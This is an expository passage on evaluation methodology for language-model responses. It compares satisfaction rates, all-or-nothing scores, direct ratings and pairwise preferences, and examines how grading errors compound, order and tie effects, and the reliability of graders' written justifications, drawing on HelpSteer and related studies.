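The rules also differ in which models they separate best. GPT-4o leads Qwen2 by only 2.5 points on the satisfaction rate but by 9.6 on the all-or-nothing score. Among the weakest models, the satisfaction rate shows the larger gaps, because nearly all of their responses fail at least one constraint and their all-or-nothing scores are low and close together. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using the satisfaction rate for small models and the stricter measures for large ones. However, CFBench deliberately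 includes contradictory constraints, which can make an all-or-nothing score of 1 impossible.

Simple counting also produces many ties, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. Five equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only six different scores. This is a drawback when developers use the scores for training, because tied scores provide no basis for favoring one response over the other.

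A more elaborate rule doesn't necessarily help, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only how verdicts were combined, keeping the automatically generated criteria and the verdicts themselves fixed. The alternatives included importance scores from 1 to 5, a second weighting scheme and adding up the criteria in groups. Neither the second scheme nor the grouping consistently improved results, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. This is compatible with the reversals above, because a new rule can change the outcome of some close comparisons without getting more of them right overall.

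### How grading errors add up

All-or-nothing scores are very sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader gets each verdict right with probability $p$, and the mistakes are independent, a response that truly satisfies all $n$ constraints gets its deserved 1 with probability $p^n$. For a grader who is right 95% of the time and a prompt with ten constraints,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so the grader wrongly fails a perfect response about 40% of the time. With three constraints, roughly the average in WildIFEval, the figure is 14%. With 21, the average in Surge AI's ComplexConstraints, it is 66%.

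Grading mistakes mostly fail responses that should pass. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, a response that breaks exactly one of ten constraints has only about a 3% chance of passing ($0.05 \times 0.95^9$), because the grader must overlook that violation and get the other nine verdicts right. All-or-nothing scores are therefore likely to be too low for good models, especially on longer lists of constraints. Grading errors could account for some of the apparent difficulty of prompts with many constraints.

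The satisfaction rate holds up much better. With the same 95% grader, a true rate of $t$ becomes, on average,

$$0.95t + 0.05(1 - t) = 0.05 + 0.9t$$

A perfect response gets 0.95 on average instead of 1, and the gap between two models shrinks by a tenth. The order of the models stays the same as long as there are enough prompts to average out the noise.

A majority vote helps a lot if graders make their mistakes independently. If three graders are each right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the share of perfect ten-constraint responses that fail drops from 40% to about 7%. In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a vague constraint such as "around 250 words" is hard for everyone, and then a vote helps less. However, when mistakes cluster on the same responses, fewer perfect responses fail. In the extreme case, a grader who misjudges every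 constraint on a few responses and none on the rest would fail only 5% of the perfect ones.

Experts disagree often enough that 95% accuracy is not a pessimistic assumption. Qin and colleagues had three experts answer each question for five responses, giving 15 verdicts per question. For 30% to 40% of the questions, at least two of the 15 verdicts differed from the majority. So at least 4% of all verdicts were in the minority, and the true share must be somewhat higher.

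### What guidelines tell graders about weighing failures

Graders who give a direct rating or pick the better of two responses have no formula for combining verdicts, so they need guidelines on which failures matter most. HelpSteer2-Preference ranks instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and graders should favour the higher criterion when two conflict. If graders take this order literally, good formatting can never make up for a broken instruction, as it could with weights.

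Instructions within a prompt also differ in importance. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for a five-day itinerary for Portugal that focuses on surfing. Graders should check all of these requirements but give the core instructions more weight. The guidelines don't specify how much more, or explain how to recognize a core instruction. In the oxygen list, the core is surely the request for actions that increase oxygen, yet the reference justification begins by discussing the capital letters. The order of the reasons may not reflect their weight, but a grader who learns from the example could easily assume it does.

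For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues tell graders to consider the overall impact of the violations rather than how many there are. In their example, the user asks "Who won the Euro 2024". Response 1 is that Spain won on July 13th in Munich, and Response 2 is that England won on July 14th in Berlin. In fact, Spain won on July 14th in Berlin, so Response 1 has two errors and Response 2 has one. Response 1 is still better because it gets the winner right, which is what the user asked about.

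A satisfaction rate could easily rank these two responses in the wrong order. If the list-writer had made the winner, the date and the place three constraints, Response 1 would satisfy one and Response 2 would satisfy two. Response 1 would then come out ahead only if the winner carried more than half of the total weight. The prompt asks only for the winner, so a list that stuck to the prompt would have one constraint and would rank the responses correctly without weights. Much of the weighting therefore happens when someone decides which constraints to list.

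The same guidelines quantify impact in one case, a response in the wrong language. If the prompt is in Chinese and the response is in English, graders take about two points off the coherence rating, on the assumption that the user also reads English. They take off four if the response is in Japanese, although a yes-or-no verdict would be the same for both.

Other projects set different priorities. For *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students rated the general quality of responses from 1 to 5. Their instructions ranked fluency first, then relevance (whether the response correctly addresses the instruction), and then substance. A fluent response that ignores a constraint could score well under this ranking but badly under HelpSteer2-Preference's, so scores from the two projects aren't directly comparable.

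People also probably don't combine criteria by adding them up, whatever their guidelines tell them to do. The best recent evidence comes from a different task, reviewing research papers. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) analyses 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score individual criteria and also give an overall rating. It fits a flexible model that predicts the overall rating from the criterion scores, with an adjustable penalty that pulls the model towards a weighted sum. The model predicted ratings in new reviews best with no penalty, and worst when the penalty forced it to be a weighted sum. The effect of a better score on one criterion depended substantially on the other scores.

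Graders of model responses may well behave similarly, although nobody seems to have tested this on prompts with several constraints. In a weighted sum, a neat heading adds the same amount to the score whether the answer below it is right or wrong, while a person might care about the heading only if the answer is right. The CFBench priorities come closer to that, because a response that fails a primary constraint can't make up for it by satisfying secondary ones.

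### Whether computed scores are more reliable than direct ratings

Qin and colleagues compared the two methods. Three experts in language technology judged responses from five models to 50 prompts, 25 each from the Easy Set and the Hard Set. They first rated every response from 1 to 5 on the scale above, then answered the yes-or-no questions for the same responses. Qin and colleagues used these answers to compute a satisfaction rate for each response.

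The two kinds of score are on different scales, so Qin and colleagues converted both into comparisons. For each prompt and each pair of models, they worked out whether an expert's scores put the first model ahead, the second ahead or the two level. They then measured how far the three experts agreed on these outcomes, using kappa. (Comparing pairs also means that it doesn't matter if one expert is stricter than the others across the board.)

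| | Direct rating | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Set (25 prompts) | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| Hard Set (25 prompts) | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 prompts | 0.284 | 0.532 |

The satisfaction rate did better, with nearly twice the kappa overall. Its advantage was larger on the Easy Set, although Qin and colleagues single out the Hard Set in their introduction.

One weakness of the comparison is that the experts always gave the direct ratings first. This was a sensible way to keep the detailed questions from influencing those ratings, but it meant that the experts already knew the responses when they answered the questions, so some of the improvement could come from the second reading. Having half of the experts start with the questions would have shown how much.

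Better agreement also does not prove that graders have caught every problem in a response. As in MCJudgeBench, the graders shared a ready-made list of questions, which helps them agree but means they can miss problems the list doesn't cover. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions focus on the explicit requests in the prompt and leave out truthfulness and harmlessness. If an expert correctly marked a response down for a false claim that no question covered, agreement on the direct ratings would fall.

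Even the experts' 0.532 is only moderate agreement. Qin and colleagues also had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answer the same questions, with three workers for each prompt and a majority vote that excluded answers of "unknown". The crowd workers' verdicts matched the experts' majority 84% of the time (90% on the Easy Set and 81% on the Hard Set). But when Qin and colleagues turned the verdicts into scores and compared pairs of models, the crowd workers' scores gave the right outcome only 51.6% of the time. In 34.7% of cases they missed a tie or showed one that wasn't there, and in 13.7% they put the wrong model ahead. Each comparison depends on all the verdicts for two responses, so an error rate that seems tolerable for single verdicts can make many comparisons wrong.

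The crowd workers cost $187.50 and the experts cost $1,416. A 2023 version of GPT-4 cost $19.40 and did better than the crowd workers. It got 89% of verdicts and 59% of comparisons right, and it reversed 3% of comparisons.

Graders can still disagree about subjective criteria when a judgement is broken into yes-or-no questions. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people gave 2,443 pass-or-fail verdicts on checklists about how models carried out open-ended tasks. Their kappa was 0.619 overall but weak for the more subjective criteria.

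*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a medical study, provides the clearest evidence that finer grading is not always better. The study hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to real patients' questions. Each of the 100 questions had one answer by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1 405B, and three of the hired physicians judged each answer. These graders rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences sampled from each, and later swapped methods on part of the material. They judged whether the answer was medically correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks.

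Bologna and colleagues reduced the original five-point ratings to three points and combined the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no result per answer. For correctness, a single incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. For relevance and risks, one good sentence was enough. They report agreement using a version of kappa that is not directly comparable with Qin and colleagues' figures.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentences, three points | Sentences combined into yes or no |
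|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

When the physicians rated single sentences, they agreed more on correctness but much less than before on relevance. This is plausible because a physician can check one medical claim by itself, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks was low with both methods. The hard part is noticing what the answer leaves out, and rating one sentence at a time doesn't help with that.

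The rating method also changed the ranking, moving the physicians' answers from last place to first. When graders rated the correctness of whole answers, the physicians' scored 0.78, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated individual sentences, the physicians' scored 0.99, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. The physicians wrote the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistake length for quality when they rate a whole answer, though their data don't prove this.

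Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Using three sentences per answer gave much the same ratings as using six, and took about as long as a whole-answer rating.

These results don't carry over directly to checklists, because a constraint is different from a sentence and one such as "formal tone" already applies to the whole response. They do suggest that for prompts with several constraints, graders could give separate verdicts on facts, counts and required parts, and a single rating for qualities such as relevance that depend on how the parts fit together.

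## Rating one response or comparing two

Satisfaction rates and direct ratings describe a single response. Many projects, including Chatbot Arena and the two later HelpSteer collections, instead ask graders to compare two responses. Each format loses some information when a prompt has several constraints.

Two more hypothetical responses to the oxygen prompt each break one constraint. Response 3 lists five good actions, marked d to h, which is one action too many. Response 4 lists four good actions but marks them with capital letters. A grader could reasonably give both a 4 out of 5, and someone who saw only the ratings would not learn that the responses need different corrections. If the grader compares them and prefers Response 3, someone who saw only that preference would not learn that Response 3 has an extra item, because the result would be the same if Response 3 were perfect.

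### The HelpSteer preference scale

The HelpSteer2-Preference graders had seven options. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, which Wang and colleagues coded from −3 to 3 with no zero, or they could choose "neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues left out a tie option because they wanted graders to look closely at small differences. HelpSteer3-Preference has the same seven options, but its guidelines also link the strength of a preference to the gap between the two helpfulness ratings.

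| Option | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference, gap in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | No difference in instruction following or correctness, only in clarity, formatting or taste | 0 or 1 |
| Better | One is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate, or the better one also has faults | 1 or 2 |
| Much better | One is correct and the other isn't, or only one follows the instructions | 2 or more |
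| Neither is valid | Neither follows the instructions or gives a correct answer | Both rated 1 or 2 |

A grader who thinks Responses 3 and 4 break equally serious constraints still has to call one of them slightly better. Under both sets of guidelines, graders should settle ties in favour of the shorter response, so this grader would probably choose Response 4, which has one fewer item to explain. The recorded preference would look the same as one based on a real difference in quality.

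The option "Neither response is valid" is only for egregious failures. In Wang and colleagues' example, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response answers 8pm and the other 10pm, but the correct answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. When two responses each break a minor constraint, graders still pick a winner.

Wang and colleagues also dropped these judgements from HelpSteer2-Preference, and from HelpSteer3-Preference they removed any pair for which even one grader had chosen this option. That is reasonable for training data, but it means nobody can use these collections to find out how often both responses fail.

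Forcing graders to pick a winner doesn't eliminate ties. Some HelpSteer2-Preference graders picked one and then wrote that the responses were equal. If two graders slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, their average rounds to zero. In total, 22% of pairs had an overall preference of zero.

The strength of a preference may also depend on who hires the graders. In HelpSteer3-Preference, overall preferences from Scale AI's graders cluster around "better" in both directions, while those from Translated, the translation company that handled the multilingual prompts, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train graders differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses were closer in quality.

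### Do the two formats give the same answer?

The most direct test is in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). The study used 720 items from an Anthropic dataset, half from the "helpful" part and half from the "harmless" part. Each item had a conversation and two possible responses from a language model. The graders were 33 computer science graduate students with an hour of training, and two of them graded each item. They rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and with the items reshuffled, compared the same responses in pairs. In the comparisons they could choose A, B or neither, and say whether the better response was a little or much better.

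Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. To compare the formats directly, they converted each student's pair of ratings into a preference.

| Agreement between the two graders | Single ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Scores at least three points apart | 9.8% | 13% |
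| Same preference (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable, but these results don't support that. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev did not choose prompts with several constraints, and some are very different, such as a user asking how to steal a car. They also left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Graders who have a list of constraints would probably agree more in either format, as Qin and colleagues' experts did when they answered set questions.

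The students' own judgements also changed with the format. A student's two ratings implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60% of the time. The kappa between a student's own labels in the two formats was 0.50 for the preference and 0.54 when it included the strength. The two formats also produced disagreement on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two graders were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. (Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 0.1.)

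Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. That may be right, but they didn't have anyone repeat the same format, so some of the change could be ordinary inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests how large that inconsistency could be. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time, which isn't far above 60%. The figure might be higher for constraints, because these people were judging how an assistant used stored information about them, which is largely a matter of taste.

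Agreement between ratings and comparisons appeared lower in an older study, partly because of ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people judge the general quality of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Ratings from 1 to 7 gave the same result as a separate comparison for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each format produced each result. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs. In most of the other mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When two responses had equal ratings, graders who compared them picked a winner about two-thirds of the time, even though they could have chosen "equal".

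In one disagreement, the graders who compared the two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The graders who rated them separately marked the dense response down heavily, partly because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. This is only one example, but it shows how an appealing style can outweigh a broken constraint in a comparison.

The two formats agree much better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings is 0.90. This is partly because graders rated both responses and then compared them in the same task. Averaging several graders also removes some of the noise that affected Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparison of individual students.

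Even so, graders showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than a five-point scale. That is plausible, but some of these preferences may not reflect a difference in quality. If three graders saw no difference and each picked a "slightly better" option at random, all three would agree a quarter of the time. Keeping the three closest judgements out of four or five would raise that figure. Graders who saw no difference could also agree by following the rule about shorter responses.

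### The order of the responses

The HelpSteer2-Preference graders favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that graders may have been more impressed by whichever response they read last.

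The ratings also favor Response 2, which got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. But graders saw both responses when rating them, so the order could have influenced these scores too, and they don't support the first explanation the way separate ratings would.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's data are more useful here, because their students also rated each response separately. In comparisons, the students preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%, the opposite of the HelpSteer2-Preference result. The first responses also did better when graders saw them alone, getting a 5 in 23% of ratings, compared with 16% for the second responses, so the students probably preferred them for their quality rather than their position. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference is almost exactly zero. These results don't rule out a small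 order effect in people, but a large one seems unlikely. Showing each pair in both orders to different graders would measure the effect directly, and randomizing the order would stop it from favouring one model.

The effect of order is much clearer in machine judges. Mikhailov and colleagues showed them the same pairs in both orders. When judging relevance, they chose the first response both times in 17.9% of cases and the second both times in 2.9%. Order can also affect machine judges' ratings of single responses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order of the score levels in the rubric and found that GPT-OSS-20B chose the first level too often, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often.

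### When more than one answer is defensible

A grader may find no clear winner because the responses are equally good or equally bad, or because each is better in a way that matters. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where nothing important favours either option, from conflict, where strong priorities favour different options. Its examples are moral choices, such as whether a runaway trolley should spare a thousand people or one's mother. Its results come from a formal model and simulations.

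The distinction also applies to Responses 3 and 4. A grader who cares about both the number of items and the letter case could be torn between them, while one who cares about neither would be indifferent. If forced to choose, both graders might record the same slight preference. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

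Forced choices also make indifference hard to distinguish from disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that graders who all choose "tie" agree with one another, while graders who split between A and B do not. If the first group has to pick a winner, its votes may split too, and the two cases then look the same. A HelpSteer2-Preference score of zero could come from either indifference or disagreement.

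The same thing can happen with a verdict on a single constraint, such as whether 165 words count as "around 150". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting graders mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this on ratings of toxic online comments, with five commercial models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with answers from graders who had to pick just one could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

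Marking every acceptable answer gives more information, but graders may find it hard to agree on the full set. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply a user's known preferences, asked two graders to select all the acceptable replies in 400 situations. Their selections matched exactly in 62.0% of the situations. In 20 situations, both graders found none of the replies acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden.

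A simpler remedy is to add options for a tie and for two bad responses. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers both, though its option for two bad responses, "both bad / cannot judge", also covers cases where the grader is unsure. The options need clear definitions. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, told graders to pick the better of two good responses and to choose "both are equal" only if necessary, for example when both were garbage, so a tie could easily mean that both responses were bad.

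*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) provides some support for Wang and colleagues' worry about fence-sitting. Individual experts judging aesthetics called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. A tie option is still worth having for prompts with several constraints, because two responses can satisfy exactly the same ones.

### Which format suits which purpose

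To diagnose failures, graders should judge each constraint separately. If that is too expensive, rating each response on its own is a better substitute than comparing two. The most relevant evidence comes from machine judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that code could check, and told four models to judge only whether responses followed them. In some pairs, both responses followed all three instructions, but one had been restyled, for example to sound more confident. The models gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time when rating them separately, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them, even though ties were allowed.

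Tripathi and colleagues then gave a confident tone to responses that broke some of the instructions. When comparing two responses, the models became much worse at recognizing the one that followed all three instructions, especially when the other broke only one or two. Single scores were barely affected. Tripathi and colleagues recommend single scores for instruction following. It's unclear whether human graders are as easily distracted, though the dense response in Bansal and colleagues' study suggests that they sometimes are.

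The case for comparisons is stronger when the goal is to rank models, because differences in graders' strictness matter less. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* differed widely in how they used the five-point scale. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and 1s and 5s made up anywhere from 10% to 81% of each expert's ratings. Individual experts' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

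Comparisons require many more judgements as the number of models grows, though. Comparing every pair of 14 models on one prompt takes 91, while rating each response takes 14. Discarding ties also makes models look further apart than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena are most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1%. If one model wins 45 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 20, its win rate is 56% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Comparisons also only rank models relative to one another, so the best model may still break a constraint in most of its responses.

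For training a reward model, the two formats work best together. The usual method for comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, adjusts the model's scores for the preferred response, $r_c$, and the rejected one, $r_r$, to reduce

$$-m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The factor $m$ is Wang and colleagues' addition. It is 1 for a slight preference and 3 for "much better", so clearer preferences have more influence. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a pair of good responses and a pair of bad ones can have exactly the same effect on training. Ratings add the missing information about how good each response is.

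On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, and their best model trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7. These differences are small, and RewardBench tests general quality, but the results give little reason to collect only ratings or only comparisons.

A training method can also look better in one test format than in the other. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human graders judged the chosen responses against a reference model's. When the graders made comparisons, training on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and training on ratings improved it by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for training on comparisons and 5 for training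 on ratings.

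## Writing the justification

Unlike a bare preference such as "Response 1 is much better," a written justification gives a second reader something to check if it states the constraint, the place in the response that meets or breaks it, the verdict, and the effect of that verdict on the score.

The reference justification for the oxygen list does this for only one constraint, the lower-case markers. The writer mentions "incorrect facts about respiration" without identifying them and calls Response 2 "not coherent/fluent" without pointing to a sentence. It's also unclear whether the capitals or the factual errors made Response 1 "much better" instead of just "better".

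A version that a second reader could check might look like this:

> Response 1 is much better than Response 2, mainly because the prompt asks for actions that increase the emission of oxygen, but items E (respiration) and F (exercise) in Response 2 use oxygen up. Response 2 also marks its items D, E, F and G, although the prompt asks for lower-case letters. All four items in Response 1 increase oxygen and have lower-case markers.

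This version has 71 words, and the original has 48. A second reader could still object, for instance, that photosynthesis is hardly an action either, but would know which items the grader had counted.

Graders learn from the examples in their guidelines, and another example that Wang and colleagues supplied for HelpSteer2-Preference is even vaguer. The prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis, an explanation of how light intensity affects it, and an account of how plants have adapted. Both responses cover all three. The writer of the reference justification prefers one for its style, formatting and additional facts, but gives no example of any of them. The writer could have mentioned that only this response describes the two stages of photosynthesis. An example about renewable energy is more specific. Its writer calls Response 1 better because it adds information about the transition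 to renewable sources and the effect on the environment, but hedges this reason with "one could consider".

### What the instructions ask for

The HelpSteer2-Preference graders had a free-text box and very little guidance on how to fill it. The one rule that Wang and colleagues mention is that graders should always call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues were much stricter:

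| | Reason for each helpfulness rating | Reason for the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2–10 sentences, 50–250 words | Typically 1–2 sentences, 10–50 words |
| Fixed opening | "The response is mostly helpful", or another of the five levels | "@Response 1 is much better than @Response 2", or another strength |
| The other response | Graders must not mention it | Graders compare the two |
| Not allowed in either | Vague statements, lists, first-person statements, links used for fact-checking, language errors, copied AI text | The same |

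The rule against vague statements is probably the most useful, although the guidelines don't define "vague". Leaving the other response out of the reasons for a helpfulness rating also makes sense, because someone may later use that rating on its own.

Two of the other rules make justifications harder to check. Without links, a reader who doubts a factual claim has to repeat the grader's search. (Ferraz and colleagues' sample answer about Taiwan did link to a news report.) For a prompt with several constraints, the clearest format is often a list with one line per constraint, and graders limited to 50 words of prose will usually have to leave something out. The rewritten oxygen justification, for example, fits only if the grader drops both the sentence about the main reason and the one about Response 1, leaving exactly 50 words.

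The fixed opening puts the score before the reasons, so software can extract the score easily and readers know from the start what the reasons are supposed to support. But a grader who has just written "much better" may look only for reasons that fit. The opening probably does little harm, because the guidelines already place both written explanations after the ratings and the preference. About 85% of the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference also stated a preference in the first sentence. A project that wants the writing to influence the judgement would have to ask for the evidence before the score.

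The order matters more for a language model, which writes one word after another. If the verdict comes first, the model can't base it on reasons it hasn't written yet. When Wang and colleagues trained models on the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications, they moved the verdict to the end.

### What graders wrote

The HelpSteer2-Preference justifications average about four sentences and 483 characters, or roughly 80 words, and 98% of them mention both responses. In HelpSteer3-Preference, which has a word limit, the average is 215 characters.

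In HelpSteer2-Preference, 7.6% of the justifications didn't state an overall preference. Some listed the strengths and weaknesses of each response without comparing them. Others compared single aspects, and some said the responses were equal, although the scale had no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues considered having a language model rewrite these justifications, but decided that the extra data wasn't worth the risk of invented content, and removed them. Discarding them was sensible for training data, but it also removed the clearest evidence that some graders had no preference, so the published justifications make graders seem more decisive than they were.

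To find out what the graders discussed, Wang and colleagues selected one justification per task and asked a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a series of yes-or-no questions about each. They also counted keywords, such as "accurate" and "wrong" for correctness or "concise" and "detailed" for verbosity. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, they published a second keyword count for the same collection, with very different results:

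| Quality | Model's classification (2024) | Keywords (2024) | Keywords (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 11.0% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 12.9% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 3.5% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 0.6% | 17.1% |

The two papers print the same keyword lists, so the difference most likely comes from how they counted. In 2025, a justification counted towards a quality if it contained at least one word from the list. In 2024, Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications contained each word, but they don't explain how they turned those counts into one percentage per quality. Averaging over the words can't explain the figure for complexity. Its list has seven words, and if each appeared in 0.6% of justifications on average, at most 4.2% could contain any of them, whereas 17.1% did in the 2025 count.

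The 2025 figures are more believable because the method is clear and the result for correctness is close to the model's, but they are still rough. The list for correctness includes "information", which a grader might use to praise a thorough response, and the list for coherence includes "list", which is likely to come up whenever a prompt asks for one. This may be why the keyword count for coherence is more than twice the model's figure.

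None of these numbers measures how often graders name a specific constraint. In the reference justification for the oxygen list, "incorrect" is the only word on any of the keyword lists, so the keywords miss the first complaint, which is about capital letters. The model's questions also don't cover whether the justification discusses a requirement of the prompt.

The word limit also affects what graders mention. Correctness words appear in 49.4% of the HelpSteer3-Preference justifications, compared with 67.7% in HelpSteer2-Preference, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the shorter texts. A short justification's failure to mention a constraint is therefore only weak evidence that the response satisfied it.

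### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Wang and colleagues also used the model to look for reasons that the guidelines did not encourage. It detected comments on style, such as how friendly, funny or persuasive a response was, in 5.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications. It detected comments on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's opinions or imitating the user's writing, in only 1.4%. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research found that both substantially influence judgements, and they take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept graders focused on substance.

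That may be true, but graders could also have been influenced by style and then written down the reasons they had been told to use. The earlier research looked at what influences a judgement, while these percentages measure what graders mention, so both can be right if people leave out some of their real reasons.

The percentages are also low partly because of the definitions. Wang and colleagues count "well written", which came up in 38.0% of justifications, as close to the official criteria rather than as style. Also, a response can only agree with a user's opinion if the prompt expresses one, and many don't.

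Instructions seem to affect what graders write. For the programming part of HelpSteer3-Preference, graders had to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. Words about verbosity appeared in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts, and words about complexity in 12.5%, compared with 8.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the guidelines, though code may also invite more remarks of this kind. The figures don't show whether the graders' preferences changed too.

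Psychologists have long doubted that people know their own reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, published in 1977, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they instead cited differences that did not exist. The HelpSteer2-Preference graders slightly favoured Response 2. If the order of the responses influenced them, their justifications would be unlikely to show it.

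Wu tested the same concern on language-model responses. Fifty people recruited online read a context and two responses, chose the better one, and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. When they missed a swap, their justifications were similar in length and timing to those they wrote when the responses had not been swapped.

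In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response that explained the link to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

However, the design made the swaps hard to notice. The justification page showed only one response, unlabelled, so participants had to rely on memory, and most people don't expect a website to misreport what they clicked. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Some participants also seem to have suspected something. Overall, 40% showed some form of awareness, and after a few unnoticed swaps, participants wrote justifications that fitted their original choice better than the response on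 the page.

The experiment shows that people can write a plausible justification for a response they didn't prefer, and that readers can't tell this from its length or fluency, but not that people had no good reason for their original choice. Graders who can see both responses while writing, and who have just checked a constraint such as lower-case markers, would probably notice a swap more often.

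Graders may also have no settled preference to report in a justification. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form their preferences on the spot, especially about values. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent graders reversed the majority view on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This seems much less of a problem for constraints with a factual answer, such as whether D is a capital letter.

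For such constraints, it also matters less whether the stated reason was the real one. A reader can confirm that Response 2 has capital markers even if the grader preferred Response 1 for its tone, but can't confirm how much the capitals influenced the grader. A good justification is therefore better evidence about the response than about the grader's thinking. To study that thinking, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by making a response friendlier without changing its content. If graders then preferred it more often and still wrote only about correctness, their stated reasons would be incomplete.

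### Whether explaining improves the judgement

Even if people can't report their reasons accurately, having to give some might make them more careful. The most direct evidence comes from a different task, judging whether web pages are relevant to a search. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge 700 pages, with five judgements per page in each version of the task. In the first version, workers only chose a label. In the second, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the third, a reviewer saw the first worker's label and excerpt, and confirmed or changed the label.

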